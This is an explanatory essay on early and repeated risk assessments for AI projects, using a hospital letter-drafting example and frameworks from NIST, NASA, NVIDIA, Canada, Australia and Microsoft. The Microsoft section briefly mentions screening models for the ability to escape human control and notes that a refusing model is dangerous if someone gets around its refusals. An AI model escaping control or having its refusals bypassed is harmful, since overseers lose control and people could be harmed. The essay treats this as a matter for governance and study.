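# Repeating AI risk assessments before and after deployment

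## What a risk assessment is and where it falls in a project

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what harm a project could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) often make several for one project. The first, the preliminary assessment, comes while the system is still a proposal. The readiness assessment comes once the system exists but before anyone puts it to real use. Any assessment after release is a reassessment.

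*AI assurance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed risk assessment methods and found no single process or common vocabulary. Most methods do share five parts: identifying the risks, ranking them, planning safeguards, arranging for monitoring and communicating the findings. The institute distinguishes risk assessments, which look at harmful outcomes, from impact assessments, which also consider good ones. It distinguishes both from algorithmic audits, in which outsiders scrutinise a system, usually after it has gone into use.

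Suppose a hospital buys a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce new text) to draft letters to patients. The company that trained the model runs it on its own computers, and the hospital's software staff connect it to the patient records. The model drafts appointment notices, explanations of test results and discharge letters. A clinician reads each draft, corrects it and signs it. Most of the letters are routine, and a mistake in one could be fixed with a phone call, but a few contain instructions about medicines, where a mistake could harm the patient.

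### Risk, hazard and safeguards

Risk is usually defined as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this definition and includes both good and bad consequences. NIST, which is now revising the framework, adapted the wording from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. The EU's AI Act defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

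A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gives the example of fuel, which is a hazard only when it is in the wrong place. Similarly, a language model that sometimes invents a dose does no harm on a computer that nobody uses, but it creates a hazard when its drafts are used in letters that patients act on.

Assessors commonly use a grid to turn likelihood and severity into a rating. The one in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a later edition of the same military standard, has four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and six of probability, from frequent down to eliminated. Each cell holds a rating of high, serious, medium or low, with a separate entry for hazards that no longer exist. The grid gives a medium rating both to a mishap that could kill someone but is so improbable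 that assessors do not expect to see it, and to a frequent injury too slight to cause a lost day of work. A manager who sees only the word "medium" cannot tell these apart, so a useful assessment records likelihood and severity separately.

For software, likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. Engineers can count how often a type of valve fails, but the Department of Defense holds that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, and that historical data cannot supply it. Its assessors therefore look at severity and how much control the software has. Software that acts with no chance for anyone to intervene needs the closest analysis, and software that only informs an operator needs less. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, where much of the risk depends on whether a clinician can catch a bad draft before a patient reads it.

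Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards apply. For the hospital, this is the risk if the model's drafts were mailed without review. Residual risk is what remains after the safeguards. The Department of Defense uses slightly different terms. Its "initial risk" is the first rating given to a hazard, which stays on file as a fixed baseline, and its "target risk" is the level the project manager plans to reach. The target is only a forecast, and a safeguard may reduce risk less than planned. For example, a plan might assume that requiring a clinician's signature will cut the risk a great deal, but the effect could be much smaller on a ward where one doctor signs forty letters at the end of a shift. The department therefore requires engineers to verify that each chosen safeguard is in place and works.

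How much residual risk is acceptable depends on an organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST doesn't set a level of tolerance. Tolerance depends on laws, sector norms and the organisation's own priorities, and it can change over time, so two hospitals with the same system and the same residual risk could reasonably disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. An assessment also depends on whose risk the assessors consider. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a technology company may understand "risk" as a threat to its finances or reputation, while the public may think first of harm to people. If a hospital has rated only its legal exposure, it still needs to assess the risk to its patients.

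### The model, the system and the two organisations

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is everything that has to work together for that output to serve its purpose. The Department of Defense includes personnel, data, facilities and services in the system, along with hardware and software. The hospital's letter system therefore includes the patient records, the instructions that the software staff wrote for the model, the screen on which drafts appear and the clinician who signs them. The system can fail even when the model does well in tests on its own. For example, the model may summarise every record accurately and still produce a dangerous letter because the software gave it the record of another patient with the same surname.

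Often no single organisation controls all of this. In the example, the company that trained the model is the developer, and the hospital, which uses it in a particular setting, is the deployer. EU law makes a similar distinction, in definitions that Digital Policy Alert reproduces. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Under these definitions an organisation can be both, and the hospital might be, since its staff built a letter system around someone else's model.

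The developer of an AI system and the organisation that deploys it each see risks that the other misses. According to NIST, developers often lack information about how a system will be used, and deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. For example, a developer that knows how its model performed in its own tests may have no idea that a hospital will use it to explain how to take blood thinners, while the hospital knows its patients but little about the model's training. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its method. The hospital therefore cannot simply adopt the developer's risk rating.

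### The stages of a project and the evidence at each

Frameworks divide the life of a project differently. Eight stages are enough to show when each kind of evidence first becomes available.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence that first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The organisation asks whether the idea is worth pursuing | A stated purpose, likely users, experience with similar systems |
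| Design | A team chooses data, connections, safeguards and the role of human staff | A specific plan that assessors can search for weak points |
| Training or purchase | A developer trains a model, or a buyer selects one | The model itself and the developer's test results |
| Testing | The team runs the assembled system on prepared cases | Measured errors of this system |
| Internal use | Staff rely on the system in real work | Their corrections, shortcuts and misunderstandings |
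| Release | People outside the organisation start to use the system or receive its output | Outsiders' reactions and complaints |
| Operation | The system runs for months or years | Incident rates, trends and the effects of updates |
| Retirement | The organisation switches the system off | Proof of what had come to depend on it |

Deployment means putting a system to real use, and it includes both internal use and release. The hospital's ward staff might use the drafts as notes among themselves for a month (internal use) before sending the first letter to a patient (release). The preliminary assessment belongs to the first two rows of the table, the readiness assessment falls between testing and the first real use, and reassessments come after release.

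At the feasibility stage, assessors have only indirect evidence because the system doesn't exist yet. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out the framework's central activities, assessors can estimate the likelihood and magnitude of impacts from the expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Testing provides the first measurements of the system itself, but under conditions the testers chose, and NIST cautions that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. NIST also notes that early and late measurements may disagree, partly because some risks may be latent at a given point.

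Researchers on MIT's AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues AI risks, used a language model to sort a collection of governance documents by six lifecycle stages. The documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, and less often in connection with collecting and processing data. These counts reflect what the documents' writers focused on and don't show at which stage a risk began. A gap in the data used to build a model, for example, may cause harm years later.

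### Checkpoints

An assessment provides information for deciding whether a project should continue, but the decision itself is a separate step. It happens at a checkpoint, where a named person or body must review the evidence and decide before the project may continue. NASA has a particularly clear version of this. Its systems engineering handbook describes "key decision points" that separate the phases of a project, from concept studies to closeout (NASA, 2019). The official who gives or withholds approval is called the "Decision Authority" (NASA, 2013).

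Such a decision can go four ways. The project may proceed, proceed with conditions, go back for redesign or stop. At the hospital, the board might:

- approve appointment notices at once
- approve discharge letters on condition that a pharmacist checks every dose for three months
- send the design back because the software cannot reliably match a letter to a patient
- drop the project

When NASA approves a project conditionally, it sets an agreed date for meeting the conditions. Without a date, conditional approval is hard to tell from unconditional approval. Commercial product developers use a similar method called Stage-Gate, in which managers compare a project with preset criteria and choose "Go", "Kill", "Hold" or "Recycle".

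NIST describes two points in an AI project at which an organisation decides whether to proceed. Once the organisation understands a system's purpose and setting, it should know enough to make an initial decision. Before deployment, it should have demonstrated that the system is safe and that the residual risk does not exceed its tolerance. NIST makes the organisation's executives responsible for decisions about risk, so the engineers who ran the tests do not also have to decide whether the results are good enough.

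An advisory review and a checkpoint can involve the same experts reading the same documents, but only a checkpoint can stop a launch. If the hospital's ethics committee writes a memo raising concerns about the discharge letters, its review is advisory unless the launch has to wait for the committee's agreement. NASA's rules for space flight projects (an interim version with an expiry date of December 2025) separate the two functions. Evaluation includes independent assessment of a project's performance, while approval belongs to the Decision Authority, who also commits to the project's cost plan when approving it. Both are necessary because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute warns, identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them.

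### Older engineering practice

Engineers were assessing risks early and then reassessing them long before modern AI. The US military first issued its safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969, and the 1977 edition set out a full sequence of analyses. Engineers made a preliminary hazard analysis at the start of a programme, while they were still comparing concepts, and updated it in the next phase. As the design took shape, they analysed each subsystem, then the interfaces between subsystems, then the procedures for operating and maintaining the whole. During early design, when a numerical probability was generally out of reach, it was generally enough to rate a hazard by severity alone. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) incorporates a change to the 2012 edition, which remains current. Under that edition, the later system analysis is meant to find hazards that nobody had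 identified before, including any that the safeguards introduced. An official must accept the known risks before the system exposes anyone to them. If experience in the field then shows that a risk is higher or lower than its earlier rating, an official must accept the revised risk too.

Phase-by-phase approval began more as a management tool than as a safety measure. According to the NASA history on Solar Views, James Webb, who ran NASA in the 1960s, wanted firmer control over new projects, and in July 1964 Robert Seamans, the agency's associate administrator, advised planning all of them in phases. Official guidelines followed in October 1965. The stated purpose in NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968) was to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit themselves. These commitments are also the reason to assess a project while the evidence is still thin.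 NASA warns in its later handbook that significant design changes become increasingly expensive from the preliminary design phase onward, well before there is a finished system to test.

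## The preliminary assessment at the feasibility stage

Assessors use the preliminary assessment to stop bad projects before much has been spent on them, to sort projects by how much scrutiny they need, and to shape the design while it can still change. They have to do all three with little more than a written proposal.

In the hospital example, they might discover that the hospital has no legal right to send patient records to the model's developer, and end the project that week. They might decide that any tool that writes about medicines needs a pharmacist's review, but a tool for rewording the staff newsletter does not. They might also ask the software staff to have the system copy every dose from the prescription record, so that the model never writes one. That change is easy to make in a plan, but could take months of rework once the hospital has built and tested the system. The Australian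 government's guidance for its agencies, *Threshold assessment*, covers all three jobs in one rule. A project with only low risks may skip the full assessment. Any other project must go through it, change until its risks are low, or stop.

According to the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), AI projects are so new that there is little historical data for estimating how likely a risk is. Some early assessments therefore rely on facts that anyone can find in the proposal, such as where the system will work and whether it can act without permission.

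### NVIDIA's three scores

NVIDIA, the American chip maker, also publishes AI models, and it sorts its own products with three such facts. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the method, which NVIDIA calls a Preliminary Risk Assessment. The document has applied since August 2025 and still appears to be the current version. During the design phase, assessors give a product a score from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes the product's risk category. NVIDIA gives these examples, which it describes as incomplete:

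| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no particular industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | A model that only returns an output when a user or program sends it an input |
| 2 | Manufacturing, financial services, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | An agent (a system that takes actions) whose behaviour is fully predictable |
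| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | An agent whose behaviour can vary |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | An autonomous agent under human oversight |
| 5 | No example | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | An autonomous agent that acts without a user's approval |

The hospital's letter system scores 3 for healthcare, 2 for text generation, and 1 for autonomy, because the model only returns a draft. NVIDIA uses the highest score, so the project falls into category 3. If NVIDIA averaged the scores instead, the result would be 2, which would not reflect the system's use in a hospital.

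The category determines how much oversight a product gets:

- In categories 1 and 2, the engineering team documents its test results.
- In category 3, the team also documents its safeguards, and NVIDIA reviews the documents periodically.
- In category 4, the product needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of the business unit's leader.
- In category 5, it needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

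NVIDIA names an approver only for categories 4 and 5, so a category 3 product requires paperwork but not approval. A hospital that adopted the scheme would probably want to add an approval step for letters about medicines.

A score this simple is coarse. Appointment notices and discharge letters both fall in category 3, although a mistake in a discharge letter could be far more dangerous. The highest-score rule can also produce odd rankings. A shop camera system that detects people at the entrance and locks the door without human approval would score 1 for retail, 1 for object detection and 5 for autonomy, which would put it two categories above the discharge letters.

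Ordinary safeguards cannot lower the category, so it is in effect a rough measure of inherent risk. In an example from Simkin and colleagues, the software that lets an automated vehicle perceive its surroundings stays in category 3 even if its perception is perfect and it has backup systems. This rule is sensible for an early assessment because safeguards are only plans at that point, and a team that could lower its category by promising safeguards would have a strong incentive to promise many.

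But restricting the use can lower the category. NVIDIA would move a category 5 model to category 4 if its engineers tested the model under well-defined conditions and then made it technically impossible to use outside them. The hospital's general-purpose language model can do much more than draft letters, so an assessor could reasonably give it a 4 for its "wide variety of distinct capabilities". The project would then need a leader's approval. The score of 2 is fair only if the hospital's software confines the model to letters. A clinician's signature reduces the residual risk but leaves the project in category 3, because the letters still go to patients.

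Simkin and colleagues acknowledge "known challenges around reliability" with the scheme, but they believe its three criteria are a better guide to risk than the amount of computation used to train a model, which some other developers and regulators use as a threshold. In an outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. NVIDIA got 16% overall, against a median of 18%, and 11% for risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17%. The best company got only 34% overall. These marks are for written commitments about catastrophic risks, and NVIDIA's actual practice could be better or worse. They don't tell us much about whether NVIDIA's scheme would sort a hospital's projects sensibly.

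### The Alan Turing Institute's questionnaire

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a much longer early assessment to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out this Preliminary Context-Based Risk Analysis, with a template of more than 130 pages.

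The project team first writes a summary of the planned system and the people it could affect. It then answers about seventy questions on matters such as the sector, the data and the role of human staff. Some answers count as moderate, major or prohibitive risk factors. Serving an essential function in healthcare is a major risk factor, and lacking a legal basis is a prohibitive one. A team that answers "no" or "unsure" to the question about legality is told to stop, though it may keep filling in the form. Leslie and colleagues also separate the risk factors that a team can change from those it mostly can't, which helps in shaping the design. The hospital can't do much about its patients being ill, but it can choose better data or give clinicians more time to check drafts.

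In the second part, the team considers forty possible harms and estimates how likely each one is. A simple sum then gives a risk index for each harm:

**risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

Gravity runs from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one, and the team has to assume the worst case. The number of people the system could affect adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, rising in steps to 2 for more than a million. Likelihood runs from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely". An index of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

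Leslie and colleagues add these numbers, rather than multiplying likelihood by severity as risk formulas usually do, because they treat the scales as roughly logarithmic. Each step up a logarithmic scale multiplies the underlying quantity by some factor, so adding two scores has the same effect as multiplying the quantities they represent.

Suppose the hospital expects its system to affect 50,000 patients over time, and the harm being assessed is that someone dies because a letter gives the wrong dose. Gravity scores 4 and the number of people adds 1. If the team thinks the harm is "possible", which adds 2, the index is 7, a high risk. If it thinks the harm is "unlikely", which adds 1, the index is 6, a moderate risk. A potentially fatal harm is never rated low, since even an unlikely one in a small project scores 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5.

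A very likely but minor harm in a small project also scores 5.5 (1 + 0.5 + 4). The US military's grid can also give different harms the same rating, but the Turing Institute's method handles this problem better because the team's report lists gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood next to the total.

Both methods base the level of scrutiny on a project's worst result. In the Turing Institute's version, a project whose highest index is high or very high should get full risk management and extensive involvement of the people it affects. The main difference is that NVIDIA's score depends on three facts the hospital knows from the first day, while the Turing Institute's risk index depends partly on likelihood, which early assessors can only guess. In the dose example, changing the guess by one step moved the risk into a different band. Leslie and colleagues partly make up for this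 by asking teams to have experts and affected people confirm that a moderate or high risk is "unlikely". They also treat the result as provisional and repeat the analysis in more depth later.

The Council of Europe has since adopted its own version, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), as non-binding guidance. It keeps an early analysis of risk factors but doesn't prescribe the formula or any other scoring method, so authorities and project teams choose their own. The early analysis is meant to let low-risk systems skip the remaining steps and to support an initial decision about whether to build or use the system at all. For that decision, the guidance suggests a set of "zero questions", including whether existing technology would solve the problem better, whether good enough data exist, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks. For the hospital's appointment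 notices, a standard letter with blanks for the date and the clinic may be enough. Risk scoring would not have led to this option, which might remove a large part of the project.

### What companies report doing

Many companies already assess AI risks early and reassess them later. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports what the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, learned from more than 60 companies. In the sequence it describes, a company first assesses the risks to decide whether a product team may develop a new application. More assessments usually follow once the team is building the system or fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose), especially around the launch. Some come after release, at fixed intervals or when the model changes significantly.

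Some companies place each proposal on a grid of risk against benefit and give the riskier ones more attention. Companies handle high-risk proposals in different ways. Several send them to a committee with members from legal, security, ethics and other teams, and senior executives, potentially including the chief executive, may make the decision. Some companies also use one assessment for a group of similar projects because they have too many new projects to assess separately, but it is unclear how similar the projects need to be.

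Two of Berrick's findings suggest that early assessments are weaker in practice than on paper. First, many companies struggle to get information from the developers whose models they use. A developer may want to protect its commercial secrets, or its salespeople may not know the answers. The hospital could easily find itself assessing a model it knows little about beyond the marketing material. Second, risk managers who call a proposal very risky may meet resistance, and leadership may tell them to work on safeguards instead. If they can never reject a proposal, the early assessment can still help sort projects and improve designs, but it can't stop bad ones.

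This evidence has clear limits. The forum read companies' public documents, held a workshop in July 2024 with more than 20 of its member companies, and then held dozens of individual meetings with members and several other companies. Companies that join a privacy organisation and attend discussions of risk assessment probably take it more seriously than most. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't compare their accounts with what they do. Berrick mostly writes of "many" or "some" companies without giving counts, and doesn't consistently separate developers from deployers. The study is good evidence that some companies assess both before building and near launch, but it doesn't show how common this is or whether companies that assess twice catch more hazards than those that assess once.

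### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

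This is an argument for two assessments, one while change is easy and another when the organisation knows more. It is strong only if both halves of the dilemma hold, and neither half always does.

Early assessors can sometimes foresee a new technology's harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience in managing environmental and safety risks. Its main objection is that a new technology can bring familiar risks. A new kind of factory may burn a known fuel and release known pollutants, so regulators can foresee the harm without understanding the new process inside. Most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation involved familiar risks like these. Even then, regulation often came late, as with cars, but it did catch up.

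The other half of Collingridge's dilemma can fail too, because control doesn't always become hard. He thought nuclear power was the strongest example of the dilemma, but the article counts it, along with civil aviation, as a success of risk management. Engineers in both industries found the rare, complicated accidents very hard to predict. Good control made up for this limited knowledge, because engineers could build in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

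The article also says that the dilemma remains severe where early knowledge is poor, which happens when the cause of harm is newly discovered, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, and when the technology's capabilities are broad and vaguely defined. The hospital's project has both predictable and hard-to-predict risks. Assessors already know what a wrong dose can do and how a letter can reach the wrong patient, so they can plan for these before the system exists. It is much harder to predict how carefully clinicians will read drafts after six months in which nearly every draft was fine. A general-purpose language model also has the broad capabilities that make early forecasts unreliable.

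Collingridge's dilemma gives limited support to assessing twice. It justifies an early assessment for the risks that people can already foresee and a later one for the rest, but it doesn't show that two assessments are enough. Collingridge was writing about consequences that become apparent as society uses a technology, and even a readiness assessment takes place before real use. If anything, his argument also supports reassessment after release. The dilemma is probably milder for a single project, because a hospital can switch off its letter system and go back to typing far more easily than a country can replace its power stations.

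Collingridge proposed remedies other than better forecasting, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite his dilemma often overlook them. His remedies include keeping other options open, choosing technology that tolerates errors and preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched. The hospital could keep its old letter templates in working order, sign a short contract with the developer, and build the software so that it can switch to another model. These are decisions for the design stage, and they make it easier to change course later if the assessors failed to foresee a problem.

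### What early screening could save

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the costs interact. Suppose 20% of an organisation's proposed projects have a disqualifying hazard. Stopping a project costs £50,000 at the feasibility stage and £2 million just before deployment. Early screening finds half of the disqualifying hazards, and the readiness assessment finds the rest.

Out of 100 projects, 20 are bad. Without early screening, the organisation stops all 20 late, at a cost of £40 million. With it, the organisation stops ten early for £500,000 and ten late for £20 million, a total of £20.5 million. The expected saving is £19.5 million, or £195,000 per project, before the cost of the screening. Even quite poor screening can therefore be worth paying for if stopping late is much more expensive than stopping early.

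The saving shrinks if late changes become cheaper. If the hospital followed Collingridge's advice and brought the cost of a late stop down to £500,000, early screening would save only £45,000 per project. Mistaken rejections also reduce the saving, and an early screen that rejects everything unfamiliar could easily cost more than it saves. If the screening also stopped one in twenty of the 80 good projects, four would be lost. If each would have been worth £5 million, the £20 million loss would wipe out the original saving.

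The calculation leaves out harm to patients because it makes the demanding assumption that the readiness assessment catches every hazard the early screening missed. When the early screening makes no mistaken rejections, 90 projects pass it, and ten of them still have a disqualifying hazard. Passing reduces the chance that a project has such a hazard from one in five to one in nine.

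## The readiness assessment before deployment

The preliminary assessment relied on plans and guesses, but by the readiness assessment the hospital has a working letter system. Assessors can try it on prepared cases, count its errors and watch clinicians use it. They also know which wards will use it, which letters it will draft and which version of the model the developer is supplying.

With this evidence, the assessors have to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. They also have to check that the system is still the one the earlier assessors rated, because projects change between approval and launch, usually for sensible reasons. Suppose the plan was to copy every dose from the prescription record. The software staff then found that a tenth of prescriptions exist only as scanned notes, so they let the model read those notes and write the doses itself. Those letters no longer have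 the design's main protection against a wrong dose, and a manager who has seen only the original rating would not know.

A system that makes errors can still pass a test by chance. Suppose testers run 300 discharge letters through the system and find no wrong doses. That is encouraging, but a system that gave a wrong dose in one letter in a hundred would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the hospital can't confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 1%. Over 50,000 letters, that would be about 500 wrong doses.

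The safeguard, clinicians' review of the drafts, needs its own test. If the testers plant 40 wrong doses and the clinicians catch 34, the catch rate is 85%, and about 75 of the 500 wrong doses would reach patients. The figure of 500 is pessimistic, but the catch rate may be too high, since clinicians who know about the test will probably read more carefully than usual. Still, the board now has an estimate to debate that nobody could have produced from the proposal.

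### Two government procedures

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that Canada's federal departments must complete for automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports official decisions about people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. A department first completes it at the beginning of the design phase. It does so again before the system goes live, to check that the results "accurately reflect the system that was built", and then publishes the revised version.

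The current questionnaire, from May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. Nearly two-thirds of the risk points come from questions about the system's data and its impact on people. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels:

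| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims gets 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 safeguard points, the department passes the 80% mark and the system's score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 safeguard points, the system stays at Level III. A single point can therefore decide the level, so a team close to the line has a strong reason to find one more safeguard to tick.

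The level determines who must approve the launch. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a Level III system to have the approval of the department's deputy head, and a human must make the final decision in each case. A Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. Levels I and II need neither approval, so the second questionnaire does not serve as a checkpoint for those systems.

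The scoring can also understate risk, especially in the first questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so on risk questions, unknown risks get the lowest score. If the benefits team could not yet answer questions worth 10 of its 90 risk points, it would score 80 points at the design stage, or 47%, and start at Level II. Once it answered them, it would move to Level III before launch, even though the project was no riskier. The Alan Turing Institute's questionnaire is more cautious and requires a team to stop if it is unsure whether its project is legal. In Canada, the second questionnaire can correct the error, but only if the team goes back to every question it couldn't answer.

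Experts from outside the project provide a further check. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, any project at Level II or above needs a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a plain summary before production. The 2025 edition describes the reviewers' job as assessing the questionnaire and its supporting documents. This should catch implausible answers, but it may miss false answers that are plausible unless the reviewers also ask to see the system run.

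Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, an agency must start an assessment at the design stage, then finalise it and apply any agreed safeguards before deploying the system. Early experiments are exempt as long as they don't risk harm, create privacy or security problems, or commit the agency to the project or to "any design decisions that would affect implementation later".

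Agencies rate both inherent and residual risk, and the inherent rating determines the oversight. If the inherent rating is high, the agency must report the reasons, the proposed safeguards and the residual risk to a responsible official. A board or senior executive must also govern the project, with a review at least once a year after deployment. Good safeguards can't exempt a project from this oversight, whereas in Canada they can lower the level of oversight.

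Canada could benefit from Australia's rule that agencies must put the agreed safeguards in place before launch. Canada's departments end up with two sets of answers that they can compare line by line, while an Australian agency that keeps editing one document may lose its original judgement. Saving a dated copy at the design stage would solve that. Australia's current policy dates from December 2025, according to ACS (2025), the country's professional body for technology workers. Agencies had a year to begin assessing, so there has been little time to see how well the rule works.

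### Microsoft's four screening points

Microsoft starts testing its most advanced models long before they are finished. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, covers five dangerous capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, working autonomously at an expert's level, escaping human control, and manipulating people at scale.

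The company screens each model at four points:

1. during pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large amount of data
2. after pre-training
3. after post-training, which shapes how the model behaves
4. before deployment

Microsoft repeats the screening at least every six months. Its framework applies to models that fall under the EU, California or New York rules on frontier AI. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

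Microsoft screens models indirectly, using standard tests of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning, on the theory that a model needs these before it can do anything very dangerous. It uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every model passes can't reveal an improvement. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" moves on to a deeper assessment. Microsoft doesn't publish the score at which this happens, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have moved on.

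The deeper assessment tests for the dangerous capabilities themselves. It includes elicitation: Microsoft's testers may fine-tune the model, give it tools or have several copies work together, to find out what a determined user could get from it. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The model then gets a rating for each capability. These are the levels for autonomy:

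| Rating | What the model can do on its own | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as programming work that takes a person less than an hour | Microsoft may deploy it under its usual rules |
| Medium | Tasks equal to a few hours of human work, with help when something complex goes wrong | Microsoft may deploy it under its usual rules |
| High | Varied tasks equal to several days of work, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | More review and safeguards first |
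| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour | More review and safeguards first |

The testers rate the model again after safeguards are added, and its risk has to come out low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough. Executives or their delegates make the final decision. They receive both sets of ratings and a recommendation, which has to include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

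Having both ratings is useful because a model that was low from the start and one that went from critical to low may look the same on the day of release, but the second depends on its safeguards to be safe. For weapons, Microsoft's definition of "low" includes a model that doesn't respond to questions about developing and delivering an attack. Both a model that knows the answer but refuses to give it and a model that knows nothing useful would fit this definition. Only the first becomes dangerous if someone gets around the refusals.

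The framework is also less complete than the table suggests, because Microsoft has not yet set any levels for two of the five capabilities, loss of control and manipulation. It is still researching how to test for them before deployment. Executives therefore have no published scale for comparing the model before and after safeguards on these two capabilities.

### Anchoring on the first rating

A second assessment adds little if the assessors repeat the first. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial value, could lead them to do so. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel gave 10, and 45 when it gave 65. A colleague's considered rating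 of "low" could plausibly have a stronger effect than a random number.

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that anchoring distorts AI risk ratings, and that optimism bias adds to the distortion by leading teams to underestimate the chance of failure. If both claims are right, an early rating will tend to be too low and the later one to stay near it.

But the best experiment on revising a judgement found no such effect. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 researchers to review a fake computer science paper. One group saw a frozen image in which the paper's method improved a rating by only 0.02 on a five-point scale. After this group had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the animated image, in which the improvement was about 0.4, and let them change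 their scores. The other group saw the animated image from the start.

The frozen image lowered the first group's initial scores, as intended, but the difference disappeared after the correction. A randomly chosen score from the other group was higher than a randomly chosen revised score about half the time, as expected without anchoring.

This is good evidence that people can abandon a first impression when the new evidence is clear. It doesn't show that AI project teams would do the same, because their evidence is usually less clear. The reviewers could change their minds easily because a technical fault was to blame, while a project team would have to admit that its own earlier rating was wrong. A trial of this size could also miss a small effect.

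Replacing the assessors reduces the embarrassment of changing an earlier rating, but new assessors can still anchor on that rating if they see it. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), novice reviewers who learned that another venue had rejected a paper became biased against it. They may have anchored on the rejection, or they may have deferred to the earlier reviewers because they assumed those reviewers were more experienced. A junior assessor might similarly defer to a senior committee that rated the project "low".

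The obvious remedy is to have fresh assessors write down their own rating before they see the old one. A little evidence supports this order. In *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, one group of 87 people judged a patient's pain from a written description, then read it again and spun a wheel designed to give a high number. Their ratings did not change significantly, but the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.07), so the number may still have had some influence. A random number is also easier to dismiss than an expert's opinion.

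At the hospital, the new assessors could receive the list of known hazards, so that they don't overlook a danger someone has already found, but not the preliminary ratings. They would rate each hazard from the test results before opening the preliminary assessment. They would then explain every difference between the two assessments, which would also show them where the system had departed from the plan.

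New assessors bring their own habits. *Wishful Thinking?*, a study of professionals who estimate workers' past exposure to harmful substances, found that many start from a mental picture of an average workplace and adjust from there. Because that picture varies between experts, two of them can follow the same steps and reach different scores. This is a reason to use more than one assessor.

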